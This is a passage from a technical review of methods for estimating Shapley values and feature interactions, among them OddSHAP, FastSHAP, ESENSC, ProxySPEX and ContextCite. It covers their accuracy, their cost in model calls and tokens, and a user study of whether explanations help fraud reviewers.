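OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, combines these ideas. It fits boosted trees only to find which groups of features interact, then runs a paired regression with extra terms for those groups. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with other methods at roughly 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives each method's squared error as a percentage of permutation sampling's.

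| Method | Film reviews, language model (14 tokens) | Cancer (30 features) | Health survey (79 features) | Community crime (101 features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | 12% | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| Boosted trees, no correction | 58% | 380% | 20% | 200% |
| Boosted trees, corrected | 5% | 270% | 7% | 21% |
| OddSHAP | 7% | 4% | 2% | 5% |

The correction always helped, but on the cancer data the corrected trees were still much worse than permutation sampling. OddSHAP was the most consistent, but it needs more than ten coalitions per feature and otherwise uses uncorrected trees. In the same tests, a method that assumes no interactions among five or more features did very well on several of the tree models but badly on the two neural networks, where such interactions are common.

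### Owen sampling

Quadrature-TreeSHAP averages a feature's contribution over every probability t that each other feature is present. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that this average is the Shapley value for any model. For models without trees, Owen sampling estimates this average by drawing random subsets of the other features at several values of t.

Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to a problem that takes more computation. They want to know which features a model needs to predict well overall, so they define a coalition's value as the accuracy of a model retrained on only the features in it. Each evaluation therefore requires a full training run. Their method, Sampling Owen, concentrates on the smallest and largest coalitions. There are few of these, and the method uses the same ones for every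 feature, so the software can store and reuse the results.

Their largest test used the community crime data, which has 121 features, too many to compute exact Shapley values. They evaluated each method's feature ranking with a deletion test, retraining the model after each removal, as ROAR does. A higher score means accuracy fell faster. They ran the test on a LightGBM model and on TabM, a neural network.

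| Method | LightGBM score | Time | TabM score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapG | 0.203 | 78 minutes | 0.238 | 14.2 hours |
| Sampling Owen | 0.201 | 5 minutes | 0.241 | 28 minutes |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.191 | 1.8 minutes | 0.199 | 10 minutes |
| Equal surplus | 0.171 | 9 seconds | 0.232 | 1 minute |

ShapG, an earlier method from the same researchers, saves time by combining each feature only with correlated ones. Sampling Owen matched ShapG's scores in a small fraction of the time. The equal surplus rule, which is far simpler, gives each feature the value it has alone and divides the remainder equally. With TabM, it came within 4% of the best score in about a minute. But it is unreliable and had the lowest score of any method on a 15-feature dataset about the strength of materials.

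Liu and colleagues prove that Sampling Owen does not converge to the Shapley value. The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, while Sampling Owen gives most of the weight to the smallest and largest sizes. More model calls would reduce the random error but not this difference.

### ESENSC

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, deliberately replace the Shapley value with something cheaper. Their rule looks at what a feature adds on its own and what the model loses when only that feature is missing, and takes the average:

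bᵢ = ½ × { [v(i) − v(none)] + [v(all) − v(all but i)] }.

If these scores do not sum to the required total, the rule divides the difference equally among the features for which at least one bracket is nonzero. In the credit example, income gets the average of 10 and 30, which is 20, and repayment history gets the average of 20 and 40, which is 30. These are the Shapley values. The calculation needs 2d + 2 coalitions, or 62 for a model with 30 features. It does not sample coalitions at random, so repeating it gives the same answer.

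ESENSC equals the Shapley value when features interact only in pairs. When larger groups interact, it can even get the sign wrong. *ESENSC* gives an example with four features, shown here in points. The last three features together are worth 100 points, and so are all four. Any other coalition that contains the first feature is worth 10, and the remaining coalitions are worth 0. The first feature never lowers the output and has a Shapley value of 7.5, but ESENSC gives it −5.

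In tests on house prices and credit data with up to 16 features, ESENSC was generally closer to the exact Shapley values than KernelSHAP and permutation sampling were. The house-price test was fairly easy because only eight features were real and the rest were random noise, which a model is unlikely to combine with other features, so the credit data are stronger evidence. The comparison did not include Leverage SHAP or the corrected trees.

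### Whether a different target counts as a saving

The Shapley value is only one way of dividing the credit among features, which is the argument for estimating a different quantity. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, exact Shapley values gave the best ranking in only one of the four settings where they could be computed. On the census data with LightGBM, Sampling Owen scored 0.073 and the exact values scored 0.070. Someone choosing which features to keep in a model wants a ranking that does well in this kind of test, and if a quantity that takes less computation provides one, they can use it instead.

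Hiraki and colleagues also prove that, for four or more features, ESENSC is the only rule that meets five conditions. The Shapley value meets all but the fifth, which is that the rule may depend on no more than 2d + 2 coalitions. The proof therefore shows that ESENSC is the natural choice for someone who has already accepted that limit, but not whether they should accept it.

For a lender that has promised applicants Shapley values, ESENSC is better thought of as an approximation whose error cannot be reduced. If every feature has at least one non-zero bracket, its scores equal those KernelSHAP's regression would give after running only the single-feature coalitions and their complements. KernelSHAP can then get closer to the Shapley values with each further batch of calls, but ESENSC stops there, and its output doesn't show whether larger groups of features matter. The lender could check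 by running a few hundred more coalitions for a sample of applicants and seeing whether the scores change.

### What remains expensive

All these methods reduce the number of coalitions, but evaluating one coalition can take many model calls. Filling in missing features with fixed baseline values takes one call per coalition, while computing interventional values takes one call per background case for each coalition.

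Suppose a model has 30 features and takes 10 milliseconds per call. At 40 coalitions per feature, one explanation takes 12 seconds with a fixed baseline and 20 minutes with 100 background cases. Using fewer background cases is faster but makes each coalition's value noisier.

Better sampling does not make the filled-in cases more realistic either. KernelSHAP uses interventional values by default, and Sarpong and Commey point out that it therefore assumes that features are independent.

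KernelSHAP and its successors also repeat the full computation for every new output, which amortised explainers such as FastSHAP avoid. Long prompts are difficult too, since even ten coalitions per token means running the language model thousands of times. ProxySPEX is designed to handle long prompts with fewer runs.

### Software

The SHAP library includes permutation sampling and KernelSHAP with paired coalitions. Its latest version listed in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026. The open-source Python library shapiq, which computes Shapley values and interactions, offers a wider choice. Its documentation lists KernelSHAP, permutation sampling, Owen sampling and the regression-adjusted method (as RegressionMSR). R users can use shapr, which pairs coalitions by default. Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute, updated shapr in January 2026.

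Leverage SHAP, OddSHAP and Sampling Owen are available as research code from their developers. ESENSC hardly needs a library, since its formula takes only a few lines of code once the coalition values are computed. The evidence for all four comes from benchmarks, so they count as research use for now. RegressionMSR is the easiest option for a team that already runs KernelSHAP and wants lower error from the same number of calls, provided the team can evaluate a few dozen coalitions per feature.

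## FastSHAP: training a network to predict explanations

Once trained, an amortised explainer, usually a neural network, avoids repeating KernelSHAP's work for every case. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to train the network without any correct Shapley values. The more obvious method, teaching the network to reproduce exact Shapley values, would require computing them for thousands of cases, which would use up much of the computation the explainer saves.

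### Training without correct answers

FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression, but instead of solving it separately for each case, it trains the network to reduce the same squared error across all the training cases at once. If φᵢ(x) is the network's score for feature i in case x, the loss is the average of

[ v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

over cases x and coalitions S, where v is the value function for that case and the sum runs over the features in S. Each training step goes as follows:

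1. Take a batch of cases and run the network to get scores for them.
2. Correct the scores so that they sum to v(all) − v(none).
3. Draw coalitions using KernelSHAP's weights as probabilities, along with their complements, and compute their values. On tabular data, the team used 32 to 64 coalitions per case.
4. Compare each coalition's value with the total of its members' scores, and adjust the network slightly to reduce the squared difference.

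The correction in step 2 divides any shortfall equally among the features. For example, the credit applicant's Shapley values are 20 for income, 30 for repayment history and 0 for postcode. If a half-trained network gives 18, 26 and 3, the scores sum to 47 instead of 50, so FastSHAP adds 1 to each, giving 19, 27 and 4. The total squared error falls from 29 to 26. Jethani and colleagues proved that the correction always reduces this total when the sum is wrong, although it can make an individual score worse, as it does for postcode here.

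The average squared miss over the six coalitions is 75 for the corrected scores. For the true Shapley values it is 67, the lowest possible. Reducing the loss therefore moves the network's scores towards the Shapley values, even though step 4 never uses them. Pairing each coalition with its complement reduces the noise in the adjustments, as it does in KernelSHAP's estimates.

With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, FastSHAP would give exact Shapley values. In practice some error remains, and a user can't reduce it by waiting longer for an explanation, the way they can with KernelSHAP.

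FastSHAP works with any way of filling in missing features. By default, it first trains another network, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's average output when some features are blank. The surrogate needs only one call per coalition, rather than one per background case, and it produces conditional values. Training the surrogate does add a second round of training.

### Early results

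Jethani and colleagues counted how many model calls other methods needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy on data about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies, with 12 to 96 features:

| Method | Calls per explanation to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired coalitions | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, running each order in reverse too | 200–500 |

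The correction contributed a lot to this accuracy. Without it, the error on the income data more than doubled, from 0.023 to 0.050.

FastSHAP saved more time on images, which the team divided into 196 patches. It explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 7.6 hours on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 18 hours on Imagenette, a set of larger ones. Training took 11.6 hours for CIFAR-10 and 2.4 hours for Imagenette. FastSHAP scored best in deletion tests on both datasets, though Grad-CAM scored almost as well on Imagenette. KernelSHAP with the surrogate did better than FastSHAP in insertion tests.

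These comparisons date from 2021. Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP have since reduced the number of calls that sampling needs, so the gap between FastSHAP and the best sampling method is probably smaller now.

### Learning from noisy estimates

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stochastic Amortization* that an explainer can also learn from rough estimates. They briefly run an ordinary sampling method on each training case and train the network to predict the result as if it were correct. This works if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero.

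The credit example shows why. Permutation sampling with a single random order gives income either 10 or 30 points, with equal probability. Both are wrong by 10. If the network predicts p, its expected squared error against these targets is

½(p − 10)² + ½(p − 30)² = (p − 20)² + 100.

The 100 comes from the noise and is the same whatever the network predicts, so the best prediction is still 20. If the sampling method also overestimated by 5 points every time, the error would be (p − 25)² + 100, and the network would learn to predict 25 however much training data it had.

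Each applicant provides only one noisy target, so the network has to average out the noise across applicants. People with similar finances have similar Shapley values but independent sampling errors, so a network fitted to all of them predicts roughly the average of their targets. A network that memorised each target would reproduce the noise. Very noisy targets also slow training.

Covert and colleagues tested the method on Imagenette, using KernelSHAP to produce the targets. The trained network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 calls per image, although its training targets were produced with roughly a tenth as many calls. Targets from a substantially biased sampling method gave poor results, as the theory predicts.

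They also compared the two approaches with equal compute. KernelSHAP used 2,440 model calls per image, while the amortised explainer used 2,257 and spent the rest of the budget on training. The amortised explainer had a lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. Anyone who needs Shapley values for a whole dataset could therefore train an explainer as a final step, since most of the computation is already done by then.

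Covert and colleagues found FastSHAP about as accurate as their own method when both used the same amount of computation. Noisy targets have the advantage of also working for other kinds of attribution, including scores for how much each training example improves a model. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, very rough estimates of those scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the accurate ones. After training on the rough estimates, a network predicted scores that had a correlation of 0.81 with the accurate ones.

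### Detecting bad explanations

An amortised explainer with a low average error can still produce some very bad explanations. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a lukewarm pizza review that a language model classified as negative. The amortised explainer missed "not amazing" and attributed the classification to "Better than", which is praise.

Their method tries to detect such cases and make extra model calls for them. It can estimate how unreliable an explanation is in two ways. The first is to train the explainer several times from different random starting points (20 in their tests) and measure how much the resulting scores differ. The second is to train another network to predict the explainer's error, using sampled explanations as the reference. The user decides what share of cases can keep only the fast explanation, and the rest also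 get a sampled one.

For those cases, the method takes a weighted average of the two explanations. If the fast explanation gives a word 12 points, the sampled one gives it 24 and the fast one has a weight of 0.25, the result is 21. The weight depends on how unreliable the fast explanation appears to be, and the developers set it in advance using a separate set of cases.

The table shows how well the method identified the more reliable half of the explanations. The figures are mean squared errors and are comparable only within a row.

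| Task | All fast explanations | Half rated most reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 0.014 | Below 0.003 |
| Predicting how widely people share a news article | 0.032 | Below 0.025 |
| Classifying Yelp reviews | 0.11 | Below 0.07 |
| Detecting toxic text | 0.032 | Below 0.007 |

The method separated good explanations from bad ones well on the income and toxic text tasks, but only slightly on the news task. On both text tasks, the network that predicts errors ranked explanations nearly as well as a ranking based on the true errors.

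Averaging also worked better than replacing the fast explanation with the sampled one. On the news and toxic text tasks, the weighted average reduced the error, but replacement increased it because the sampled explanations were worse on average than the fast ones.

The extra computation is moderate if few cases need it. Sampling 12 random orders for a 100-token review takes 1,201 calls, so if one review in five is sampled this way, the average is about 240 calls per review. On the Yelp data, sampling that share of reviews made the worst 4% of explanations rank words more accurately than the worst 10% had before. However, the network that predicts errors is trained on the same kind of data as the explainer, so it may also fail on inputs unlike any in training.

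### When training pays for itself

An amortised explainer saves computation only if people use it enough. The break-even point is

number of explanations = calls used in training ÷ calls saved per explanation.

Suppose a lender trains an explainer on 20,000 past loan applications, going through them 20 times with 50 coalitions per application each time. That takes 20 million model calls. If each explanation would otherwise take about 2,000 calls, training the explainer saves calls overall once the lender needs more than about 10,000 explanations.

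The break-even point depends heavily on the method FastSHAP is compared with. The best sampling method in the 2021 tests matched FastSHAP with 200 to 500 calls, which would raise the break-even point to between 40,000 and 100,000 explanations. In the image experiments, the reported running times imply that FastSHAP broke even with KernelSHAP after about 130 images on Imagenette and 1,500 on CIFAR-10. Breaking even with Grad-CAM, which is already fast but does not compute Shapley values, would take more than half a million images on either dataset.

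The calculation also assumes that the explained model stays the same. When the lender retrains its credit model, the old explainer describes a model that is no longer in use, and the lender has to train a new one. The explainer therefore has to pay for itself between one retraining and the next:

| Credit model retrained | Explanations needed per day | If explainer training takes half as many calls | If each explanation saves only 200 calls |
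|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 27 | 14 | 274 |
| Monthly | 333 | 167 | 3,333 |
| Weekly | 1,429 | 714 | 14,286 |
| Daily | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

An out-of-date explainer can be hard to spot because FastSHAP's correction makes the scores sum to the new model's output even if the individual scores are wrong. A lender would need to check a sample of the scores against KernelSHAP each time it retrains the model.

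*LightningSHAP*, by Napolitano and Cagliero (2026) at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, replaces FastSHAP's surrogate and explainer with a single network to reduce the computation needed for training. Adding up the network's scores for the features in a coalition also estimates the model's output for that coalition, so the network can do both jobs after one round of training.

On eight of ten tabular datasets, this cut training time by 25% to 61%. On a credit dataset with 23 features, training time fell from 31 minutes to 12. On the two smallest datasets, training took about 50% longer but still less than five minutes. LightningSHAP's error was lower than FastSHAP's on all ten datasets, but permutation sampling was far more accurate than either. On the credit data, the errors were 0.083 for FastSHAP, 0.033 for LightningSHAP and 0.003 for permutation sampling.

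Napolitano and Cagliero also simulated a system for detecting network attacks, using connection records from a 1999 competition. They retrained the detection model and its explainer every day for a week. LightningSHAP reduced total training and explanation time by up to 70% compared with FastSHAP, and had lower error on all seven days. This makes daily retraining more practical, but a service with only a few hundred explanations a day would still do better with sampling.

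### Explaining a model without calling it

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, January 2026) needs no new training for each model. It is meant for people who have a table of cases and a model's predictions for them, but no access to the model itself. An applicant or regulator examining a lender's private credit model might be in this position.

ExplainerPFN is based on TabPFN, a network that takes a whole table as input and makes predictions about it without further training. To train ExplainerPFN, the researchers generated hundreds of thousands of artificial datasets. For each one, they randomly generated a network of causes and effects, used it to produce data, trained a small neural network on those data and computed its Shapley values. ExplainerPFN learned to predict the Shapley values from the data and the small network's outputs.

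Given a new table, it estimates how likely each feature's score is to fall in each of many narrow ranges, and takes the average. It then shifts the scores so that they average zero across the table and rescales them to fit the spread of the model's predictions. Finally, much as FastSHAP does, it adjusts each case's scores so that they sum to the right total.

This approach is fundamentally limited because different models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose a table lists both monthly and annual income. One model might use only the first and another only the second, yet both could give every applicant the same score. Their interventional Shapley values would be completely different, but no one could tell from the table which model the lender used. ExplainerPFN therefore estimates the typical attribution for such data and predictions, so it is a poor way to prove, for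 example, that a lender does or does not use postcode. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend it as a triage tool and advise checking important findings against the model where possible.

Across 11 real datasets with 4 to 10 features, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's estimates and the exact Shapley values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. It was highest for detecting forged banknotes and only 0.16 on German credit data, the closest of these tasks to a loan decision. ExplainerPFN became less accurate as the number of features grew. TabPFN did better than ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11 datasets when the researchers gave it ten correct explanations to learn from, so even very limited access to the model helps.

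Whether ExplainerPFN saves time depends on the model. For a small neural network, SHAP took an average of 1.6 seconds to produce 1,000 feature scores, while ExplainerPFN took 2.7 seconds. For a random forest with 500 trees, SHAP took 95 seconds and ExplainerPFN took 2.3. The paper elsewhere gives shorter times for SHAP, 0.23 and 8.5 seconds, but the pattern is the same. When the model is small and available, ordinary SHAP is faster and more accurate. Anyone with access to a random forest can also use TreeSHAP, so the main reason to choose ExplainerPFN is lack of access to the model.

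### Whether explanations help people decide

All these methods aim for a small numerical error, on the assumption that accurate scores are useful. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai tested that assumption with people. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing features. They trained amortised explainers for every version so that speed and software would not affect the comparison.

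Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases involving card fraud, loans, home-equity credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. Each case showed the model's risk score and the person's or transaction's details. Most cases also included an explanation, which was a bar chart of the four features with the largest scores and a short statement of reasons. The reviewers decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and, if they had seen an explanation, said whether it was clear or confusing. The study collected 3,735 reviews.

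None of the eight versions reliably made reviewers' decisions more accurate or faster than showing no explanation, but several made reviewers more confident. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 58% higher with conditional values, 55% higher with a version based on counterfactual examples, and 49% higher with a version that filled gaps with each feature's average value.

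Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, in which people trust a machine too readily. Reviewers' accuracy did not change in the study, but an analyst who feels surer of a wrong decision may be less likely to check it or ask a colleague.

The usual technical measures poorly predicted which explanations people found clear. Replacing missing features with zeros gave the best deletion score, and the explainers for that version were among the most accurate at identifying the top feature, but reviewers rated it the most confusing of the eight versions. The version they found clearest draws each missing feature independently from the data, which can create unrealistic cases.

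The amortised explainers were least accurate on the two versions that raised user confidence most. Their top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run only 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% for the counterfactual version. The study did not vary accuracy separately, so it cannot show that the errors themselves raised confidence, but it does suggest that user confidence is a bad test of whether an explanation is correct.

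The accuracy estimates are imprecise enough that some versions could still offer a moderate benefit, and five professionals are too few to settle whether they help experienced analysts. The reviewers also worked in a controlled setting and did not have months to learn from the explanations.

Numerical error is still worth measuring because an explainer with a large error misdescribes the model. But reducing the error from 0.08 to 0.03 is not evidence that people will make better decisions. A bank choosing a fast explainer would need to compare the explainer's scores with those of a slower, more accurate method, and then compare its analysts' decisions with and without the explanations.

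### Level of use

None of this work documents production use. Jethani and colleagues, Covert and colleagues, Napolitano and Cagliero, and Fonseca and Stoyanovich have all released code, but their evidence comes from benchmarks and simulations. The closest case is the audit at Feedzai, which used a test system connected to real fraud-review pipelines. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that live risk systems need explanations within milliseconds, which amortised explainers can provide, but they do not report that Feedzai or its customers run one on live transactions.

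## ProxySPEX: explaining language model answers with fewer queries

FastSHAP suits loan applications because they all have the same entries, but prompts vary in length and content. A prompt that includes retrieved articles can contain hundreds of sentences. Explaining a single answer usually requires sending the model many altered versions of the prompt. With each query, or model call, a model with billions of parameters has to process the text again.

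Words also matter in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The praise depends on having both "never" and "fails", and without "never" the sentence becomes a complaint. Methods such as SHAP give each of these words a positive score, which doesn't show that dependence.

To compare altered prompts, researchers need to reduce the model's output to a number. For a classifier, they can use its score for the chosen class. For a written answer, they usually measure how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the altered prompt. If removing a passage makes the original answer much less likely, the passage mattered to that answer.

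### Interactions

In the credit example, income and repayment history have an interaction of 20 points. Each feature's Shapley value includes half of those points, so a reader can't tell from these values that the interaction exists.

A formula can keep it separate. Let a be −1 if income is present and +1 if it is missing, and let b do the same for repayment history. The value of any coalition is then

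20 − 10a − 15b + 5ab.

The last term is the interaction. Its coefficient is 5 because the 20-point difference combines four coalition values, and the term raises or lowers each of them by 5. Without this term, the formula is wrong by 5 points for every coalition and accounts for 93% of the variation in the model's output. Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by this share, called R², and estimate it on random masks they did not use to build the explanation.

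Finding the important terms is harder with more features. A prompt with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods considered every group up to a chosen size, which limited them to about 20 features.

### SPEX

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, avoids this search by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It works as follows:

1. Query the model with batches of carefully chosen masks. The outputs of each batch combine into 256 totals, each of which is the sum of a different set of coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
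2. Repeat each batch with some parts switched, so that masked parts return and visible ones disappear. In the credit example, switching income reverses the sign of every term that contains a. If a total changes sign when either income or repayment history is switched, its large coefficient belongs to the pair.
3. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other totals. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its total, so repeat until no more appear.

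Switching hundreds of parts one at a time would take too many queries, so SPEX switches them in groups. It chooses the groups using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering digital messages from noisy signals. The pattern of sign changes identifies the parts in the interaction, even if noise corrupts some of the signs.

For one HotpotQA question, which came with 128 sentences from Wikipedia articles, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two uses of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".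 This combination is typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been answering that familiar version instead of the altered one.

SPEX requires a lot of queries, about 20,000 for 100 parts and interactions of up to five, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

### ProxySPEX, step by step

ProxySPEX, from largely the same team, replaces the specially designed masks with random ones and uses a proxy model to find the interactions:

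1. Mask a random selection of the prompt's parts, typically about half, and record the model's output. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the output from which parts were present.
3. Convert the trees into a formula like the one above, using the sparse Fourier method that Gorji and colleagues developed for tree models, and keep only the largest terms. In tests on reviews and image captions, about 200 were enough.
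4. Refit the coefficients of those terms to the recorded outputs if this improves predictions on held-back queries.

In the credit example, suppose a tree tests for income first. If income is missing, the output is 0 or 20 depending on repayment history, which can be written as 10 − 10b. If income is present, the output is 10 or 50, which can be written as 30 − 20b. Step 3 takes the average of the two branches, 20 − 15b, and adds a times half their difference, −10a + 5ab, to get the formula above. This step requires no further queries because the software reads the interactions from the trees.

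### The hierarchy assumption

Training builds a tree one test at a time, each time adding the test that most improves the tree's predictions. This process easily finds the interaction between income and repayment history because each also matters alone. ProxySPEX therefore depends on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that when a group of parts has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too.

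Butler and colleagues checked this by running SPEX on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, classifying film reviews and matching images with captions, until its formula had an R² above 0.9. They then took each of the largest interactions and removed one member at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting subgroups were also among the largest terms.

That is strong evidence for those tasks, but it comes from a small text classifier and an image-and-text model, neither of which writes answers. For models that do, the evidence is indirect, namely that ProxySPEX predicted their outputs well.

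The assumption fails if parts matter only in combination. Suppose a model's output is 50 when two sentences are both present or both missing, and 0 when only one is present. Adding either sentence leaves the average output at 25, so splitting on that sentence alone doesn't improve a tree's predictions. In a simulation with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the boosted trees performed poorly. A user can detect this failure by checking the proxy model's predictions on fresh masks, although a low R² doesn't show which interactions are missing.

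### Results on four datasets

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews and 50 examples from each of three other datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Parts of each input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Decide whether a review is positive | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using several articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | Answer questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | Llama |
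| MS-COCO | Match images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

The team compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that sets most scores to zero and ignores interactions. ProxySPEX reconstructed the models' outputs about 20% better on average (roughly 15% to 25%, depending on the number of queries). LASSO is a harder baseline to beat than SHAP, whose scores predicted outputs worse than a constant guess in the team's earlier tests. ProxySPEX kept improving with more queries after LASSO had stopped. Removing the parts that ProxySPEX rated most important also changed the output over 20% more than removing the parts LASSO rated highest.

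On film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. DistilBERT and CLIP are small and fast, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold for a large language model, where queries take up more of the total time.

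### Attention heads and training images

The "parts" can also be components of the model itself. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, which move information between tokens. They tested three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time, or 96 heads, switching off random selections of heads while the model answered 120 history questions. Collecting 5,000 results took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

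They then used ProxySPEX to decide which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. This held for early, middle and late layers at every size tested. Interactions within a layer mattered more in later layers. However, the heads that matter for history questions may differ from those that matter for other subjects.

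Measuring how training images influence a prediction takes a full training run for each query. ProxySPEX reused 300,000 image classifiers that other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of 50,000 images. It found near-duplicate images whose combined influence on a prediction was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and other images whose combined influence was larger than that sum. The evidence is mainly examples from 60 test images, and few teams could afford to train 300,000 models themselves.

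### The token bill

Language model providers usually charge by the token. The ProxySPEX tests used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries for an input with n parts. For a 2,000-token prompt with 80 sentences of equal length, the lower setting requires about 1,000 queries. With half the sentences masked, each query has about 1,000 tokens, so one explanation uses about a million input tokens, roughly 500 times as many as the original prompt.

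This assumes that a single placeholder replaces each masked sentence. If the software instead replaces each masked token with its own placeholder, the bill doubles. Scoring words instead of sentences also costs much more, because a 300-word text takes about 5,000 to 20,000 queries.

Simpler methods reduce the bill by giving up information about interactions:

| Method, for the 80-sentence prompt | Queries | Input tokens | Finds interactions |
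|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX, at ten times the queries of ProxySPEX | 10,000 | 10 million | Yes |
| ProxySPEX | 1,000 | 1 million | Yes |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 81 | 160,000 | No |
| ContextCite | 32 | 32,000 | No |
| AttriBoT, testing paragraphs first | 30 | 26,000 | No |

### ContextCite

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the passages that a model receives along with a question. It removes random selections of sentences, records the probability of the original answer each time and fits a LASSO model to the results. Each sentence's weight in the LASSO model is its score. The LASSO model predicts log-odds instead of probabilities because a sum of scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

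In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 queries were enough to explain an answer based on a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many queries as sentences, but LASSO can use fewer because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In this example, the effect of removing both important sentences was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear model described the answer well.

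Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested three uses of the method. Giving a Llama model only the highest-scoring sentences made it better at judging whether its own answers were correct, and regenerating the answers from those sentences made them more accurate. The method also gave the highest score to prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants to take control of the model's response, more than 95% of the time.

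### AttriBoT

Removing one sentence at a time is simple but repeats a lot of work. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce the computation in three ways:

- **Reuse stored results.** A language model processes text from left to right, so removing sentence 50 does not affect its calculations for the first 49. Storing them should halve the work, and made the method about 1.6 times faster in practice.
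- **Test paragraphs first.** AttriBoT removes whole paragraphs, keeps the most important ones and then tests only their sentences. The figures in the table assume eight paragraphs, of which it keeps two.
- **Use a smaller model.** A smaller model from the same family can score the larger model's answer. Scores from 8-billion and 1-billion-parameter Llama models had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

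Combining these made the calculation more than 300 times faster, so it took a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. Agreement with human annotations fell by only about 10%. Saving time with stored results and smaller models requires suitable software and access to related models, which a customer of a commercial service may not have.

Each method looks best on tests that resemble its own procedure. Liu and colleagues judge AttriBoT by how well it reproduces the results of one-at-a-time removal, while one of ContextCite's main tests measures how well its scores predict the effects of random removals, which is what it is trained to do.

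Removing passages one at a time also has a serious weakness in retrieval systems, which often supply two passages containing the same fact. Removing either leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero. ContextCite can give both a positive score, but only a method that finds interactions can show that either passage would have been enough. A developer could start with ContextCite, test its predictions on new masks, and switch to ProxySPEX only if those predictions are poor.

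### FeatureSHAP

Another way to save queries is to divide the prompt into fewer parts. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for requirements, method signatures and blocks of code instead of tokens. A prompt with six parts has only 64 coalitions, few enough to run the model on every one.

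FeatureSHAP compares the text the model produces for each coalition with its original output, so it works with commercial models that do not provide probabilities. But the model must generate a new answer for every coalition, which takes more computation than scoring an existing answer.

Larger parts are also easier to interpret, though a low score can still be ambiguous. If a programmer asks for code that treats capital and lowercase letters the same and that requirement scores near zero, the reason may be that the model missed it or that the model would have met it without being asked. The programmer has to check the code to find out which.

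When Vitale and colleagues added irrelevant text that did not change the output, FeatureSHAP gave it very low scores. In a survey, 37 professionals who regularly program with language models found the explanations useful for judging code and summaries. The survey is evidence of demand, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found in their fraud-review study that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions.

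### Successors and limits in 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, the most direct successor to ProxySPEX. Both methods fit boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs. ProxySHAP then scores each interaction with one pass through the trees, instead of using the sparse Fourier method, which slows down on deep trees.

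Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by a large factor. Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based proxy, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks. In a test on CLIP, the simplest version of ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the time.

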